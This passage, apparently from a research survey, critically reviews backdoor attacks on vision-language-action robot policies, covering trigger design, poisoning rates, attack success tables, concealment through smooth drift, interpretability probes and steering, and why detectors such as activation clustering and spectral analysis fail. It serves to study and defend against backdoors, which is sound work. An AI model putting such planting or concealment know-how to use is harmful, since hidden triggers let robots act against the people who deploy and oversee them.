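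Xu, Shang and colleagues also claim that the drift is hard to notice because it begins smoothly, whereas earlier backdoors cause abrupt movements. This contrast is doubtful for BadVLA, whose published paths also start normally and diverge gradually. A sudden, constant offset was about as effective as the smooth one, so smoothness matters only for concealment.

The mathematical argument for smoothness does not cover the end of the attack. The offset applies to displacements, which determine the hand's speed, and it is largest when the altered part of the demonstration ends. If the demonstration then continues without the offset, the speed changes abruptly, and a filter that checks for such jumps might detect the change.

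### The attacks under one protocol

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested BadVLA and TabVLA in *AttackVLA*, the same study that tested printed patches on a real arm. They planted each backdoor in three policies and ran the policies on LIBERO. They also introduced BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a whole movement sequence chosen by the attacker. Its trigger combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction, and its training objective is the sum of the ordinary imitation losses on clean and poisoned demonstrations.

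The comparison does not include GoBA or SilentDrift. The table gives average attack success rates for the others.

| Attack | Stated definition of success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | π0-fast on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, pixel patch | Task fails | 100.00% | 99.50% | 98.75% | Not tested |
| BadVLA, mug | Task fails | 98.05% | 98.30% | 98.65% | Not tested |
| TabVLA, visual trigger | Arm stays still | 97.00% | 73.75% | 94.00% | 20.0% |
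| BackdoorVLA | Robot carries out the attacker's sequence | 75.35% | 51.63% | 48.23% | 50.0% |

BadVLA therefore causes near-total disruption on three architectures in simulation. The exact rates are less informative because they include ordinary failures, as Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for SpatialVLA on the Long suite, where the versions backdoored with BackdoorVLA completed only 19% of tasks without the trigger. If a clean SpatialVLA is similarly weak there, most of BadVLA's reported success on that suite would have occurred without an attack.

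TabVLA also remains effective in simulation, but the stated definition of success doesn't fit the attack well. The attack is meant to open the gripper, which an arm can do while moving. TabVLA's 97.00% success rate on OpenVLA therefore can't be compared directly with the 98.67% in *DropVLA*, which measures whether the gripper opened in time.

On the real arm, TabVLA succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials. *DropVLA* reports the same rate for the same kind of arm, tasks and number of trials, so the two papers probably describe one experiment and should not count as independent confirmation. Xu, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the changing camera view. The trigger, a cube, stayed in one place on the table, but its position in the image changed as the robot moved. This explanation is plausible because, in their simulations, moving the mark within the image could disable the trigger.

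BackdoorVLA's 50% success rate on the real arm is lower than most of the headline figures, but it is the strongest result of the three attacks that Li, Zhao and colleagues tried there. The policy completed only 60% of its normal tasks without the trigger, so it may have carried out the attacker's sequence nearly as reliably as its skill allowed. A robot is also much less likely to put chicken in a rubbish bin by accident than to fail at a task, although the published results include no control with a clean policy.

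In simulation, BackdoorVLA averaged 66.68% with a phrase alone, 46.21% with an object alone and 58.40% with both. Text triggers seemed less effective in *DropVLA*, but the amount of poisoned data may explain the difference. In *DropVLA*, text triggers worked when 5% of the data was poisoned but became unreliable at 1.25% and below. Li, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 4% of the data for BackdoorVLA.

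Some of the BackdoorVLA figures are also uncertain. The average for π0-fast is 48.23% in the main comparison but 43.20% in a separate test of poisoning rates, although the poisoning rate appears to be the same for both figures.

### Poisoning one module of a robot system

Some robots use separate modules instead of one end-to-end policy. For example, a vision-language model may locate the object named in the instruction, a planner may choose the steps, and a conventional controller may move the arm. TrojanRobot, later titled *Robot Collapse*, attacks robot systems built around vision-language models. According to Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, the attacker inserts an extra module before the original image encoder to disturb the system's perception.

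Suppose the instruction is to pick up a cup, and the trigger makes the perception module give the position of a knife instead. The planner and controller work correctly with this false information, so the robot picks up the knife. The attacker does not have to teach the system a new movement or alter the controller, but does need access to the system's components. A GoBA attacker only has to contribute data.

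If the modules in a modular system exchange object names and positions, a tester can compare the reported position with the camera image to find the faulty module, then replace it with a trusted one and repeat the trial. The parts of an end-to-end policy instead exchange feature vectors with no obvious meaning, and fine-tuning on poisoned data can spread the backdoor over many weights.

BadVLA lies between these cases, because its first stage alters only the image-processing part of an end-to-end model. *BEAT* describes a backdoor in agents that plan their actions with a vision-language model. When a chosen object appears, the agent switches to the attacker's multi-step plan. If the agent writes out its plan, a tester can see the change before the robot acts on it.

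### Why ordinary tests miss these backdoors

These attacks preserve performance on normal scenes, either because the training objective includes a separate term for it or because most demonstrations remain clean. If the trigger never appears in a test, the backdoor won't activate, so running 5,000 attempts instead of 500 won't help detect it.

A backdoored policy can score higher than the original. On the Long suite, OpenVLA's average success without the trigger was 53.7% before the GoBA attack and 58.9% after it, so a customer who compared only these scores would choose the backdoored policy.

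BackdoorVLA is somewhat easier to notice on π0-fast, where the altered policies completed 75.50% of clean tasks, compared with 85.5% for a different π0-fast checkpoint in Lu and colleagues' sensor study. But poor fine-tuning could also lower the score, so a low score would justify further investigation but would not be evidence of a backdoor.

Tests with altered lighting, backgrounds or extra objects cover more situations, but they reveal a backdoor only if one of the changes resembles the trigger. Even then, a tester may mistake the result for ordinary fragility. If a policy fails whenever a red mug is on the table, the mug could be a trigger or just an unfamiliar distraction. Running a trusted policy in the same scene would help to tell which.

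The robot's own state can trigger a backdoor, so a tester could inspect every camera image and find nothing suspicious. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the attacker pairs a particular configuration of the robot's arm with chosen actions in the training data.

### Flaws in the policy and flaws in the robot's software

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own simulators and robot arms. The results show that such backdoors are possible, but not how often anyone has used one against a working robot.

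Reports of hacked robots need careful interpretation because the fault may lie outside the learned policy. An intruder who exploits a weak password or an unprotected network connection may be able to send commands directly to the motors, making the robot move dangerously even if its policy is sound. A software update may fix that problem. If the policy has a backdoor, the software can work as designed and still pass a harmful action from the model to the arm. An update that leaves the weights unchanged would not remove the backdoor.

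Investigators can separate the two cases if the robot stores its sensor readings, the policy's outputs and the commands sent to the motors. If the motor commands differ from what the policy's outputs should have produced, the fault lies after the policy. If the policy produced the harmful action from accurate sensor readings, the cause could be a backdoor, an adversarial object in the scene or ordinary fragility. If the sensor readings were false, investigators have to find out whether someone tampered with them.

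*FlipVLA* (2026) presents a backdoor that an attacker plants only by flipping bits in the policy's stored weights. If an intruder can change those weights through a flaw in the robot's software or hardware, the policy may contain a backdoor even though its training data and original checkpoint were clean.

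## What do a policy's internal activations reveal?

A tester who watches a rollout can see how the robot moves, but not which parts of the scene or the instruction led to the movement. With white-box access, the tester can record the policy's activations at each layer. Probes read a chosen quantity from the activations, sparse autoencoders break them into simpler parts, and interventions change them while the policy controls the robot. None of these methods alters the policy's weights.

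### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the policy many times and records the activation vector h at one layer together with a quantity y, such as the height of the gripper. The researcher then fits a simple formula, usually a linear one:

ŷ = w · h + b

Fitting the probe sets the weights w and the constant b so that the prediction ŷ is as close as possible to y. If the probe also predicts y accurately on recordings that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains information about the gripper's height.

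A policy may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, a layer might encode the colour of the wall only because the image encoder passes it on. A probe would read the colour correctly even if the colour had no effect on the arm's movements.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLA models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They gave the policies several kinds of prompt, including correct, empty and negated instructions, and linear probes identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

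### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in h is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites h as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Grant and colleagues' version uses these formulas:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The encoder, W, computes a value for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the others to zero, which gives the sparse code z. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder, Wᵀ, adds up the directions of the active features, scaled by their values in z, to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation h and ĥ. If h is (3.0, 1.0) and ĥ is (2.8, 1.1), the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Another loss term brings unused features back into use.

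Training needs no labels, so the features are unlabeled, and a researcher has to infer what each one represents from when it is active, which is only correlational evidence.

A small loss also doesn't guarantee that ĥ contains everything the policy needs. Researchers check this by replacing h with ĥ at one layer throughout a rollout and measuring how much task success drops.

### Interventions

To find out whether a policy uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information in the activations and observe the robot. They can set a feature to zero, multiply it by a number, add a chosen direction to the activation vector h, or copy in activations from another rollout. Intervening to get a particular change in behaviour, such as slower movement, is called steering.

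To edit a feature, researchers usually add only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + Wᵀ(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited code. The part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in place, so reconstruction errors can't be mistaken for an effect of the edit. A large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any policy, so researchers also need to test a random change of the same size.

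### Maps and goals in small maze solvers

Maze-solving networks are small enough to study closely, and researchers know what a correct internal map of a maze would contain. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers on mazes written as text that listed the connections between neighbouring cells. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features for individual connections, and a separate analysis of the network's attention patterns was consistent with these features.

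The team then edited this internal map to test whether the model used it. Activating the feature for a missing connection changed the model's behaviour more easily than suppressing the feature for an existing one. The models could also handle more connections than any training maze contained when the team added them by editing the map, but they failed when given the same mazes as text. The models therefore used the map in choosing a path, but their ability to build it from text was limited.

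*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a convolutional network that moves a mouse through a maze. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on mazes with cheese near the top right corner. In other mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese's position. By editing these channels, they could redirect the mouse without retraining the network, but only partly, because the network represents its goals redundantly.

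Both studies combine a readable representation with an intervention that changes behaviour. VLA models are much harder to study this way because they have up to billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance what their internal representation of a kitchen table should look like.

### Steering with words

In a language model, the last layer turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same final step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer favours, a technique known as the logit lens. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied a related idea to the weights of VLA models. Each feed-forward layer in a transformer produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

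output = a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + aₘ(x)wₘ

The input x determines the weights aᵢ, while the vectors wᵢ stay the same. Häon and colleagues projected each vector onto the vocabulary and read its highest-scoring words. For some vectors in the trained robot policies, these words were related, such as "slow", "slowest" and "calm", even though the policies output only actions. To test whether these vectors affect movement, the team used the words to select groups of vectors and held their weights at a fixed value while the policy ran.

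With OpenVLA on LIBERO's Long suite, steering with the "fast" groups led to 27.73% more hand movement on average than steering with the "slow" groups. The standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so some settings had a large effect and at least one had almost none. Because the 27.73% compares the two kinds of steering with each other, it doesn't show how much either one changed the normal speed.

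The team then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real UR5 arm, using demonstrations that varied in height or speed, which the instructions did not mention. Over ten rollouts per condition, the "low" group produced the lowest paths, while the "high" group and random vectors had little effect. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unsteered actions while the software recorded the actions the steered policy would have taken. The "slow" group produced the smallest predicted movements, but the test did not show that a steered arm moves slowly in a closed loop.

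These results are evidence that some word-related vectors influence movement. The experiments measured height and displacement, but not whether the robot still completed its tasks. The method uses no autoencoder, so it loses no information through reconstruction.

### What continuous actions take away

For a policy with action tokens, such as OpenVLA, the logit lens can show which movement bins score highest at an intermediate layer. A bin gives the size of a movement but not the reason for it. The action expert in π0.5 uses flow matching and has no bins, so there is no vocabulary for reading its intermediate predictions.

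Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that a person can judge the meaning of a language model's next word at once, but a slightly different motor command may be either noise or the beginning of a failure. Researchers often have to run the whole task to find out which, so each test is slow.

π0.5 still has a vocabulary in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that supplies information to the action expert. Jin and colleagues therefore tried Häon and colleagues' method there on a real Mobile ALOHA arm, with vectors for colour words and an instruction to approach some chips. Over ten rollouts per condition, the vectors for red and yellow did not consistently move the arm towards chips of that colour, and their effects overlapped with those of random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.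 This does not refute the results for height and speed, because Jin and colleagues tested a different policy and a different kind of behaviour.

### How much success reconstruction costs

Continuous actions make a policy's activations harder to interpret, but they also seem to make the policy more tolerant of small errors in those activations. The table compares average success on LIBERO with normal activations and with activations reconstructed at a single layer. A range means the result depended on the layer.

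| Policy and location | Tested by | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layers 0, 16 and 24 | Jin and colleagues | 68.0% | 0.0–0.2% |
| OpenVLA, last layer | Jin and colleagues | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language model | Jin and colleagues | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | Jin and colleagues | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |
| π0.5, action expert | Grant and colleagues | 89.9% | 81.3% |
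| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues | 95.4% | 80.1% |
| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 95.2% | 50.6% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | Grant and colleagues | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | Grant and colleagues | 83.9% | 80.0% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the policy never succeeded. Jin and colleagues explain that a small error can move an action token into a different bin, and each of the seven tokens depends on the ones before it. The failed robots typically stopped moving, so their camera image stayed the same and the policy kept producing the same near-zero action. OpenVLA-OFT has the same language model but outputs real numbers, and it kept most of its success, which supports this explanation.

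The autoencoder's design also matters. Grant and colleagues tried a version for π0.5 that reconstructed only the average of the activations for the 50 planned actions and used it for every action. This version accounted for over 95% of the variation, but the policy's success rate fell to 3.3%, probably because the policy could no longer distinguish early steps of the plan from late ones. X-VLA, by contrast, did better with the average, with a success rate of 80.4%.

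In Grant and colleagues' tests, π0.5's average success also depended heavily on the number of active features. With 32 features per position, it fell from 87.5% to 45.4%. With 128, it was 85.4%, compared with 85.8% for the normal activations. A tester therefore has to measure success under reconstruction for each autoencoder, layer and policy. If most of the success is lost, the features leave out something the policy needs.

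### Features that change at events

Since the action expert has no vocabulary, Jin and colleagues relate its features to what the robot is doing. They approximate the path of the robot's hand with straight lines between time points, using the fewest points that keep the lines close to the path. These points often fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. They then group points from different attempts at the same task that have similar images, robot states and progress through the task. A group counts as an event if it appears in at least half of the attempts.

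Each feature receives a score for how sharply its activation z changes around an event at time t:

score = max(0, sum over δ from −5 to 5 of q(δ) · z(t + δ))

The template q describes a short pulse, a jump up or a jump down. Its values add up to zero, so a feature that is equally active throughout gets a score of zero. A high score means only that the feature is correlated with the event. To test the features' effect on behaviour, Jin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and ran the policies on LIBERO. The table gives average success rates, with ranges over the tested layers.

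| Feature set to zero | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5, vision-language model | π0.5, action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.7–96.8% | 96.4% |
| Changes most at events | 48.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 0.0–15.2% |
| Most active over the whole task | 63.5% | 94.0–96.7% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Random | 68.7% | 95.8–96.3% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events had a much larger effect than features that were merely very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the policy from working. Removing a single feature from the vision-language model had little effect, but removing 16 random ones together at its first layer reduced success on the Goal suite from 97.8% to 8.0%.

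These differences do not prove that the autoencoder found meaningful units. Setting a very active feature to zero changes the activations more than setting a weak one to zero, and the size of the change alone could cause the failure. Jin and colleagues tested this with weaker edits of equal size. In π0.5's action expert, suppressing the selected feature lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%. An edit along a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, lowered it to 79.5%, and an edit along a random direction lowered it to 89.0%. Suppressing the sparse feature was therefore more disruptive than a random edit, but hardly more than an edit based on the much simpler principal component method. None of the weaker edits had a clear effect on OpenVLA, so its 19-point loss has yet to be compared with the effect of a control edit of equal size.

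The features also seem less specific than their links to events suggest. When Jin and colleagues selected a feature for its response in one task and suppressed it in another, the success rate fell by about as much as in the original task. For OpenVLA, the losses were 17.8 and 17.3 percentage points. The features may represent parts of movement that many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping. The top features also changed when the autoencoder was retrained with a different random seed, with at most two of the top five matching between runs.

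A feature can alter a movement without causing failure. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in π0.5's action expert by half, the maximum height of a bowl rose by 6.1 cm on average, and all 30 attempts still succeeded. But this feature came from the random selection, not from the ranking by events. In a further experiment, amplifying a different feature raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm, and not at all when the instruction was unrelated to lifting. The edits adjusted a movement the policy was already making rather than starting a new one.

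Jin and colleagues changed features in the action expert of a fine-tuned π0.5 while it moved a real arm toward red or yellow chips. At the last layer, stronger suppression left the hand farther from the chip of the colour named in the instruction. This is evidence that the features affect the approach on real hardware, but it does not show that they represent colour, because general disruption could have the same result. The team kept the edits within a narrow range because stronger ones could cause large, sudden movements near people.

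Grant and colleagues describe further interventions on real robots. They report that *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026) used features in π0.5 to influence which object the robot chose when given no instruction. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) combined linear probes with small corrections to the activations to change π0.5's grasp and its choice of object.

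### Replaying one task during another

Editing a single feature cannot show whether a policy is looking for an object or repeating a movement to a remembered place, because in the training data the object and the place go together. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced much larger parts of the activations. They recorded a successful rollout of task A, then ran the policy on task B and overwrote its activations at every step t:

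activations of B at step t ← activations of A at step t

The researchers reasoned that if the activations contained a general command such as "pick up the cup", the robot should find the cup in the new scene. If the activations instead contained a movement to a fixed place, the robot should repeat the path from task A.

The team determined which task the robot was following by comparing the direction of its actions with the direction of the actions in normal rollouts of A and B. The main measure excluded steps that were almost equally close to both. The table gives the simulation results.

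| Policy | Success at task B | Actions closer to A, near-ties excluded | Actions closer to A, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The result is clear for π0.5. A random change of the same size gave between 45.5% and 50%, about what chance would produce. The X-VLA result depends almost entirely on how near-ties are treated. The GR00T N1.5 result depends almost entirely on the measure used, with 57.0% of actions closer to task A by direction of action but only 6.7% by the hand's actual velocity.

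SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for changes to its action expert and 25.6% for changes to its vision-language model. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way the two parts exchange information at alternating layers. But for technical reasons they replaced only part of each layer's output in this model, which could also explain the weaker effect.

The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, after fine-tuning it to a 76.2% success rate on seven tasks. When they replaced the policy's activations with ones from a block-stacking task, the arm switched from moving a soft toy to stacking blocks in all 26 trials. The reverse switch succeeded in 18 of 26 trials, and most of the failures occurred because the toy was hard to grasp. The arm never switched without the replacement, and it switched in one of 48 trials with random changes to the activations.

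The team then moved the objects 10 to 15 cm away from their recorded positions. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and often closed its gripper on empty air. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 learns movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why moving an object reduces performance so much on the robustness benchmarks.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the policy has already worked out most of the movement. On the real arm they reused the same starting noise, and they report that the replacement then reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm would therefore return to the old position even if the policy had originally found the object by sight. Without the replacement, the policy did reach for the displaced object. The experiment shows that the last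 layers contain a specific movement, but it does not show that the earlier layers ignore where the object is.

The order of the recorded activations also mattered less than expected if they were replaying a movement. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the steps of task A, 87.0% of the test episodes still counted as following task A, compared with 100% in the correct order. The measure seems to detect a general tendency to move towards task A's target as well as an exact replay.

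Some of their behavioural results are better evidence of memorised positions. When they changed the object's name in the instruction but not the scene, the final position of π0.5's hand did not change significantly. On one task, the policy failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. These results agree with Fei and colleagues' finding that policies fail much more often when the target object moves.

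### Restoring a goal without an instruction

A policy that ignores "do not" or an object's name may still depend on its instruction. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on the Object suite and from 92.6% to 5.8% on the Goal suite, where the same scene allows several goals. To find out where the policy gets its goal, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler text of the same length and edited the activations in the vision-language model.

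For π0.5, the researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and for the filler, then added this single direction at one early layer. For GR00T N1.5, X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, they added a separate difference at each position. The table shows how many simulated attempts completed the chosen task.

| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
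|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 91 of 100 | 86 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 3 of 100 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler and edit for this task | 113 of 150 | 93 of 100 | 50 of 90 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler and random edit | 6 of 150 | 10 of 100 | 3 of 90 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler and edit for another task | 2 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 |

This is the study's most convincing evidence that information readable from the activations also controls behaviour. The edit supplied a goal, while edits of the same size for other tasks did not. SmolVLA also responded, but only when the edit used a different value at each position. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded, perhaps because it processes the image and the instruction in one stream and has no separate vision-language model to edit.

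The researchers calculated each edit from rollouts in the same scene with the true instruction, so the edit restores a task that the policy already knows in that scene. They did not test whether an edit could override a conflicting instruction or try the method on a real robot.

### Locating and predicting failures

If a probe can still read the correct task from a failing policy's activations, the fault may lie in a later part of the network. Grant and colleagues apply this argument to a fine-tuned π0.5 that fails when objects move. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) reports such failures on real robots and attributes them to changes in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes decode the relevant information with over 99% accuracy, so the problem must arise later, in the action pathway.

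The researchers' interventions make this plausible. Changing the action expert usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while changing the vision-language model more often left it idle until time ran out. The researchers suggest that testers use these signs to locate a fault. But the probes with over 99% accuracy identify the prompt or the task, and a policy can correctly encode the instruction to pick up the soup while encoding the wrong position for the can. Ruling out a fault in the visual encoder would require a probe that correctly reads the moved object's position in failed attempts. The signs also come from faults that the researchers created, and ordinary failures may look different.

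Activations can also indicate whether an attempt probably succeeded. Jin and colleagues averaged OpenVLA's activations at one layer over each attempt and trained a probe to distinguish successes from failures. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the original activations scored 0.89 to 0.98 across the four LIBERO suites, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 from the sparse features and 0.54 to 0.64 from the task alone. Sparse features therefore keep much, but not all, of the information about success. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* also studies failures using sparse features.

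A probe that averages over the whole attempt can use information from after a failure, such as a dropped object, so its accuracy does not show that it could warn an operator in time. To test that, a tester would have to evaluate the probe on only the steps before the failure. The probe is also trained on past failures and may miss kinds absent from its training data. This is a serious gap for backdoors, because the tester does not know their triggers, although TrustVLA and TMT use activations to look for them.

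## Can a backdoor be detected without retraining the policy?

A tester can look for a backdoor before deployment or while the robot is running. Before deployment, the tester has to determine, without knowing the trigger, whether the checkpoint contains a backdoor. While the robot is running, a monitor checks whether a trigger is present at that moment. The monitor has the advantage of observing how the policy processes the triggered image, but it has to decide within a fraction of a second, and it is of little use if it also raises alarms during ordinary rollouts.

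### Auditing the weights

A weight audit uses a classifier to detect backdoors from a model's weights. Researchers train the classifier on many models, some of which they have backdoored. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier to models from TrojAI, a research programme that ran backdoor-detection competitions.

One round used language models with three tasks and three architectures, and the method needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations. With only about 23 training models each, many classifiers performed poorly. After the researchers added more models, the average AUC was 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

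On the hardest task, the audit worked better on the less complex architectures. The researchers suggest that a model with spare capacity can learn a trigger without obvious changes to its weights. If so, a VLA model with billions of weights would be hard to audit. Producing a large set of reference models would also be expensive. TrojAI later added separate rounds for reinforcement-learning agents, which are included in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), but the AUC of 0.77 is for language models and is weak evidence about robot policies.

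A tester who has the model from which a policy was fine-tuned can compare the two sets of weights. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair method that ranks the parts of the network by how much their weights changed and resets the 20% that changed most. If large changes marked the location of the backdoor, the reset should have disabled it.

After the reset, the trigger still reduced the success rate of policies with the BadVLA backdoor by an average of 99.9%. The average reduction was 60.1% for INFUSE, an attack designed to survive later fine-tuning on clean data, and ranged from 20.9% on the Spatial suite to 98.9% on Goal. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so the size of a change is a poor indicator of whether it is malicious. However, the experiment tested repair rather than detection, and a classifier trained on weight changes might still detect that a policy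 has been compromised.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester can also judge a checkpoint by searching for the trigger. The tester looks for one small change that produces the same wrong output on many different inputs, much as an attacker searches for a universal perturbation. With an image classifier, the tester can repeat the search for every label and check whether one label requires an unusually small change.

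A robot policy has no short list of labels to check, and the harm from a backdoor may take time to appear. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) examines this delay in reinforcement-learning agents that play against an opponent. A backdoored agent was hard to recognise from its first step after the trigger, but its accumulated reward was clearly lower after about 40 steps. A tester who searches for triggers by this drop in reward therefore has to simulate dozens of steps for each candidate trigger.

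Optimised patches such as UADA also make clean VLA policies fail, so finding a harmful patch is not evidence of a backdoor. The tester would have to show that the patch is smaller or more reliable than those the same search finds for clean policies.

How closely the search must match the trigger depends on the attack. Dai and colleagues point out that a noise-tolerant trigger can create "pseudo triggers", similar inputs that also activate the backdoor and could reveal it. The DropVLA trigger, by contrast, almost stopped working when the mark moved to another part of the image. The experiments on TrojanTO, TrustVLA and TMT do not include trigger reconstruction, so they give no detection rate for it on sequence-model policies.

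### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank can't find the backdoor by testing the classifier.

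Their first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The supplier adds a check to the original classifier h:

h̃(x) = the supplier's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. A tester who can only query the two classifiers has no practical way to find any input on which they differ. Even a tester who has seen several triggered inputs can't create a new one.

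A tester with the code or weights might find the added check. The second result covers this white-box case for two simple kinds of network. The first compares each input with many randomly chosen waves, and training sets only the weights given to the results. The supplier follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but draws the waves from a distribution that only looks random. Shifting an input slightly in a secret direction then changes the network's answer. Telling the rigged waves from honest ones would require solving a problem related to those behind lattice cryptography. The second kind of network has a single hidden layer, and its proof assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data is hard.

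These undetectability results apply only to binary classifiers and to testers with a realistic amount of computing time. The white-box proofs do not cover transformers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether similar backdoors are possible with other training methods.

Goldwasser and colleagues' triggers also differ from those in the robot studies. The supplier must compute a new change for each input, and a signature must reach the classifier without errors. Someone who controls the software between the camera and the policy could meet both requirements, but a printed sticker seen from changing angles probably could not carry an exact signature. Most VLA attacks instead use a fixed object or mark as the trigger and plant the backdoor through fine-tuning data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually leave detectable traces.

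The theorem therefore rules out a general test that could certify any clean checkpoint as free of backdoors, but not tests that find particular attacks. It also compares a clean model with a backdoored one before any trigger appears. A runtime monitor receives the triggered input, which the basic definition does not cover.

### Two tests that failed on TrojanTO

Dai and colleagues tried two detection methods on Decision Transformers that they had backdoored with TrojanTO. Both methods look for the trigger in the policy's activations. Activation clustering groups the activations for a set of inputs, on the assumption that triggered inputs will form their own group. It found none of the triggered inputs, and none of its alarms were correct (0% recall and 0% precision).

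Spectral analysis finds the main directions in which activations vary on normal data, then flags inputs that deviate too far from this pattern. The table gives the share of triggered inputs it detected, followed by the share of clean inputs it wrongly flagged.

| Threshold | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% / 8% | 100% / 37% | 1% / 32% |
| 1.5 | 0% / 5% | 100% / 15% | 0% / 12% |
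| 2.0 | 0% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 0% / 4% |
| 2.5 | 0% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| 3.0 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

At a threshold of 2.0, which gave about 4% false alarms on all three tasks, the method detected every trigger on HalfCheetah and none on Hopper or Walker2d. On those last two tasks, it flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones at almost every threshold.

Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of clustering to the structure of the Decision Transformer's input. States, actions and returns-to-go produce very different activations, while adding the trigger to a state changes its activations much less. Clustering would then group activations by token type instead of separating triggered inputs from clean ones.

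This plausibly explains why a method that mixes all the tokens fails, but the evidence is indirect. Dai and colleagues support it with a two-dimensional map in which activations from a clean and a backdoored model look nearly identical. But both models were processing clean trajectories, so the map contains no triggered inputs and can't show what hides them. A backdoored model should resemble the clean one on clean data, because the attack trains it to. The explanation also doesn't account for HalfCheetah, where spectral analysis detected every trigger even though the policy has the same three types of token.

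Activation-based detection may still work on Decision Transformers. The policy computes each action from the activation at the current state's position, so a trigger that changes the action must also change that activation by the last layer. A tester knows which positions hold states and could compare their activations only with each other, which would remove the differences between token types. The published tests do not include this comparison, and they cover only one training run and one target action.

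### TrustVLA: finding the suspicious part of the image

TrustVLA monitors a VLA policy while it runs, without changing its weights. The user needs access to the activations and some rollouts without a trigger, but no examples with one. Fu, Guo and colleagues start from the logit lens, which at each layer gives every token a score for each of the V entries in the vocabulary. They convert each score into a positive amount of "evidence" and add these amounts up to get E. The token's uncertainty at that layer is:

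uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

With no evidence, the uncertainty is V/(2V) = 0.5. If E equals V, it is 1/3, and if E equals 6V, it is 1/8. This number is only for comparing tokens and is not the probability that the policy is wrong.

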